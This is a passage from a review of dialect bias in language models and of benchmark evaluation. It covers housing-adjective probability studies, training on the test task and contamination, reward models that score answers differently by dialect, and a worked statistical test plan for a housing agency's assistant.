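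At Dalhousie University in Canada, Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to housing. They used 260 sentences in four versions: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Ten open models had to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, the researchers calculated

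$$q = \log P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \log P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{standard})$$

after adjusting for the adjective's length. A score of 0.18 means that the adjective is about 20% more probable for the dialect. The average for negative adjectives was 0.154 for African American English, 0.123 for Nigerian Pidgin and −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English.

Scores for negative adjectives alone can mislead, because a dialect may make every adjective more probable. In the roommate prompts, Nigerian Pidgin raised the score for "loud" by 0.349 and for "quiet" by 0.327. The next table therefore shows the average score for negative adjectives minus the average for positive ones, calculated from the published averages. A value above zero means the description was worse than for standard English.

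| Writer as | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Neighbour | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Roommate | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

By this measure, African American English has a clear disadvantage, while Nigerian Pidgin has a small one on average. Some words still showed large differences for Pidgin, with "foreign" more than twice as probable for a neighbour and "corrupt" 68% more probable for a tenant.

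The table contradicts one of the study's conclusions. Abdullah and Orji write that models favour Nigerian Standard English in tenants but penalise it in neighbours and roommates. They base this on an average over all adjectives, in which a lower probability of "dangerous" counts against the writer. When the two kinds of adjective are separated, the models favour this variety in all three roles. Even this preference may have little to do with Nigeria, because a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and the Nigerian Standard English sentences were more predictable to the tested models than the American ones.

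The effects are also modest. When the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or blue, the scores still varied, and the dialect scores were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. The study also measured probabilities rather than decisions. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes it in the context of AI tools that select tenants, but the experiment did not include such a tool. In Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, an interview with both researchers, Orji recommends testing models on their users' dialects before deployment. Such a test should include the decisions a product makes, since a small shift in probabilities may change many of them or none.

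A model's text can also affect people who use it as their own. Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University finding that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to wording associated with women. Someone who sends such a reply to a client might seem less competent even if every fact in it is right.

### Training on the test task

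Training on the type of question a benchmark uses can give a language model an advantage, much as recognisers trained on audiobooks do better on audiobook tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. It differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves get into the training data.

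They tested 56 models and described each one's accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The parameter $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

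The researchers then trained all 56 models further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved the most, and $\theta$ fell to about half a point on both tests, which shows that most of the newer models' apparent advantage had come from earlier training on similar questions.

Two other benchmarks help separate practice from memorised answers. In their usual format, the option assigned the highest probability as a continuation counts as the model's answer, and newer models had no advantage over older ones. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt, as in MMLU, newer models did better on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice is the more likely explanation.

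Private or new questions protect against memorised answers, but a model that has practised multiple-choice questions keeps its advantage on unseen ones. Testing in several formats helps, particularly if one of them resembles how people will use the model. Giving every model the same further training removes the advantage more directly, but it requires access to the models' weights. It is also more useful to researchers comparing training methods than to customers, who will use the model as it is.

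ReDial also needs newer, private test pairs. Its problems have been available since 2024, so developers can now train on the dialect versions. If a model's gap between the standard and dialect versions were small on ReDial but larger on new pairs of similar difficulty, training on ReDial would be a likely explanation. Speech recognisers showed a similar pattern. They copied fewer transcript errors on parliamentary speeches recorded after their release, which suggests they had trained on the older transcripts.

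### Where text differs from speech

A recording usually has one correct transcript, but a request for advice can have many good answers. The best substitute for a reference answer is probably to have speakers of the dialect compare responses. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) did this for several models. Gemini Flash with reasoning stood out at recognising features of the dialect, but people clearly preferred the replies of a small GPT model. A preference may reflect tone more than correctness, though, and not everyone wants a chatbot to answer in their dialect.

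Automatic judges are cheaper, but their scores can depend on the dialect of the question. Yang tested ten reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once following a problem in standard English and once following the problem's dialect version. For eight of the ten, the difference between the scores was statistically significant, and which version scored higher depended on the subject. On average, scores were higher with standard English for programming and with African American English for planning, though the differences were small.

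Developers often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check it for test questions, though some developers do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplicates and meaning. Checking exact wording alone misses paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Developers can also adapt to a test without training on any of it, by scoring against it repeatedly. Outsiders can look for contamination by writing new questions after a model's release. But these may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them isn't proof of contamination unless people or older models find both sets about equally difficult.

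Groups are harder to identify in text, since many people who speak a dialect write standard English. Even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify dialects in *DialectLLM* (2026). The tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* come from a collection whose creators inferred users' race from their location and social networks, which misclassifies some people. Recruiting self-described speakers, as Lin, Mao and colleagues did, avoids such guesses. But writers paid to use their dialect may use more of it than they would with a chatbot, so the results could overstate the gap for a typical user.

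Finally, a recogniser usually has one task, while a language model's task depends on the prompt. GPT-4o's gap on ReDial was 11.6 points with one prompt and 4.3 with another. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model rated two versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. A finished product can be tested with the instructions it will have in use, but the results may not apply after the developer changes those instructions.

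### A worked evaluation

Suppose a city housing agency wants a text assistant that answers tenants' messages and marks each one as urgent or routine. Many tenants speak African American English and some speak Chicano English. The agency tests each group separately, and the numbers below are for speakers of African American English.

The agency recruits 76 people who describe themselves as speakers of African American English. Each person receives 20 situations as pictures and short notes, such as a leak, a date and an amount of rent. For each situation they type one message as they normally would and one in standard English, in random order. Another speaker checks that both messages contain the same facts. An editor also writes a second standard English version of the standard message, to show how much any rewording changes the assistant's answers. The agency writes the situations after the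 assistant's release and keeps them private.

The test uses the assistant's real instructions. Graders see the facts that a correct answer must contain, such as a deadline, but not the tenant's message. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which the assistant answers only the standard version correctly, and $c$ the share in which it answers only the dialect version correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $b - c$ at the usual 5% level, the agency needs about

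$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[b + c - (b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

independent pairs. With $b$ = 6% and $c$ = 3%, that is 776. Pairs from the same writer are not independent, however. If their correlation is 0.05, the design effect for 20 pairs per writer is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the number to 1,513. The 76 writers supply 1,520.

| Invented result, number of pairs | Dialect version right | Dialect version wrong |
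|---|---|---|
| Standard version right | 1,290 | 100 |
| Standard version wrong | 50 | 80 |

The assistant answers 91.4% of the standard messages correctly and 88.2% of the dialect messages, so the number of wrong answers rises from 130 to 180. McNemar's test, which Lin, Mao and colleagues and Yang also used, compares the 100 pairs with the 50:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(100-50)^2}{100+50} = 16.7$$

Dividing the test statistic by the design effect gives 8.5, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. The gap is 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.5. If 70 answers are right only for the first standard wording and 65 only for the second, then the assistant is sensitive to any rewording, but only the dialect produces a clear net loss.

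Before the test, the agency decides that the assistant passes only if the whole interval lies below 3 points. It applies the same limit to how much more often the assistant marks only the standard version of a message as urgent than only the other version. This measure can reveal unequal treatment even if the answers are equally accurate, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. An assistant with no real gap has about an 80% chance of meeting either limit. If the estimated gap is small but the interval is too wide, the agency can recruit more writers before deciding.

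The assistant in the table fails on accuracy. It would also fail, regardless of its averages, if it marked a reported gas leak as routine in any version.
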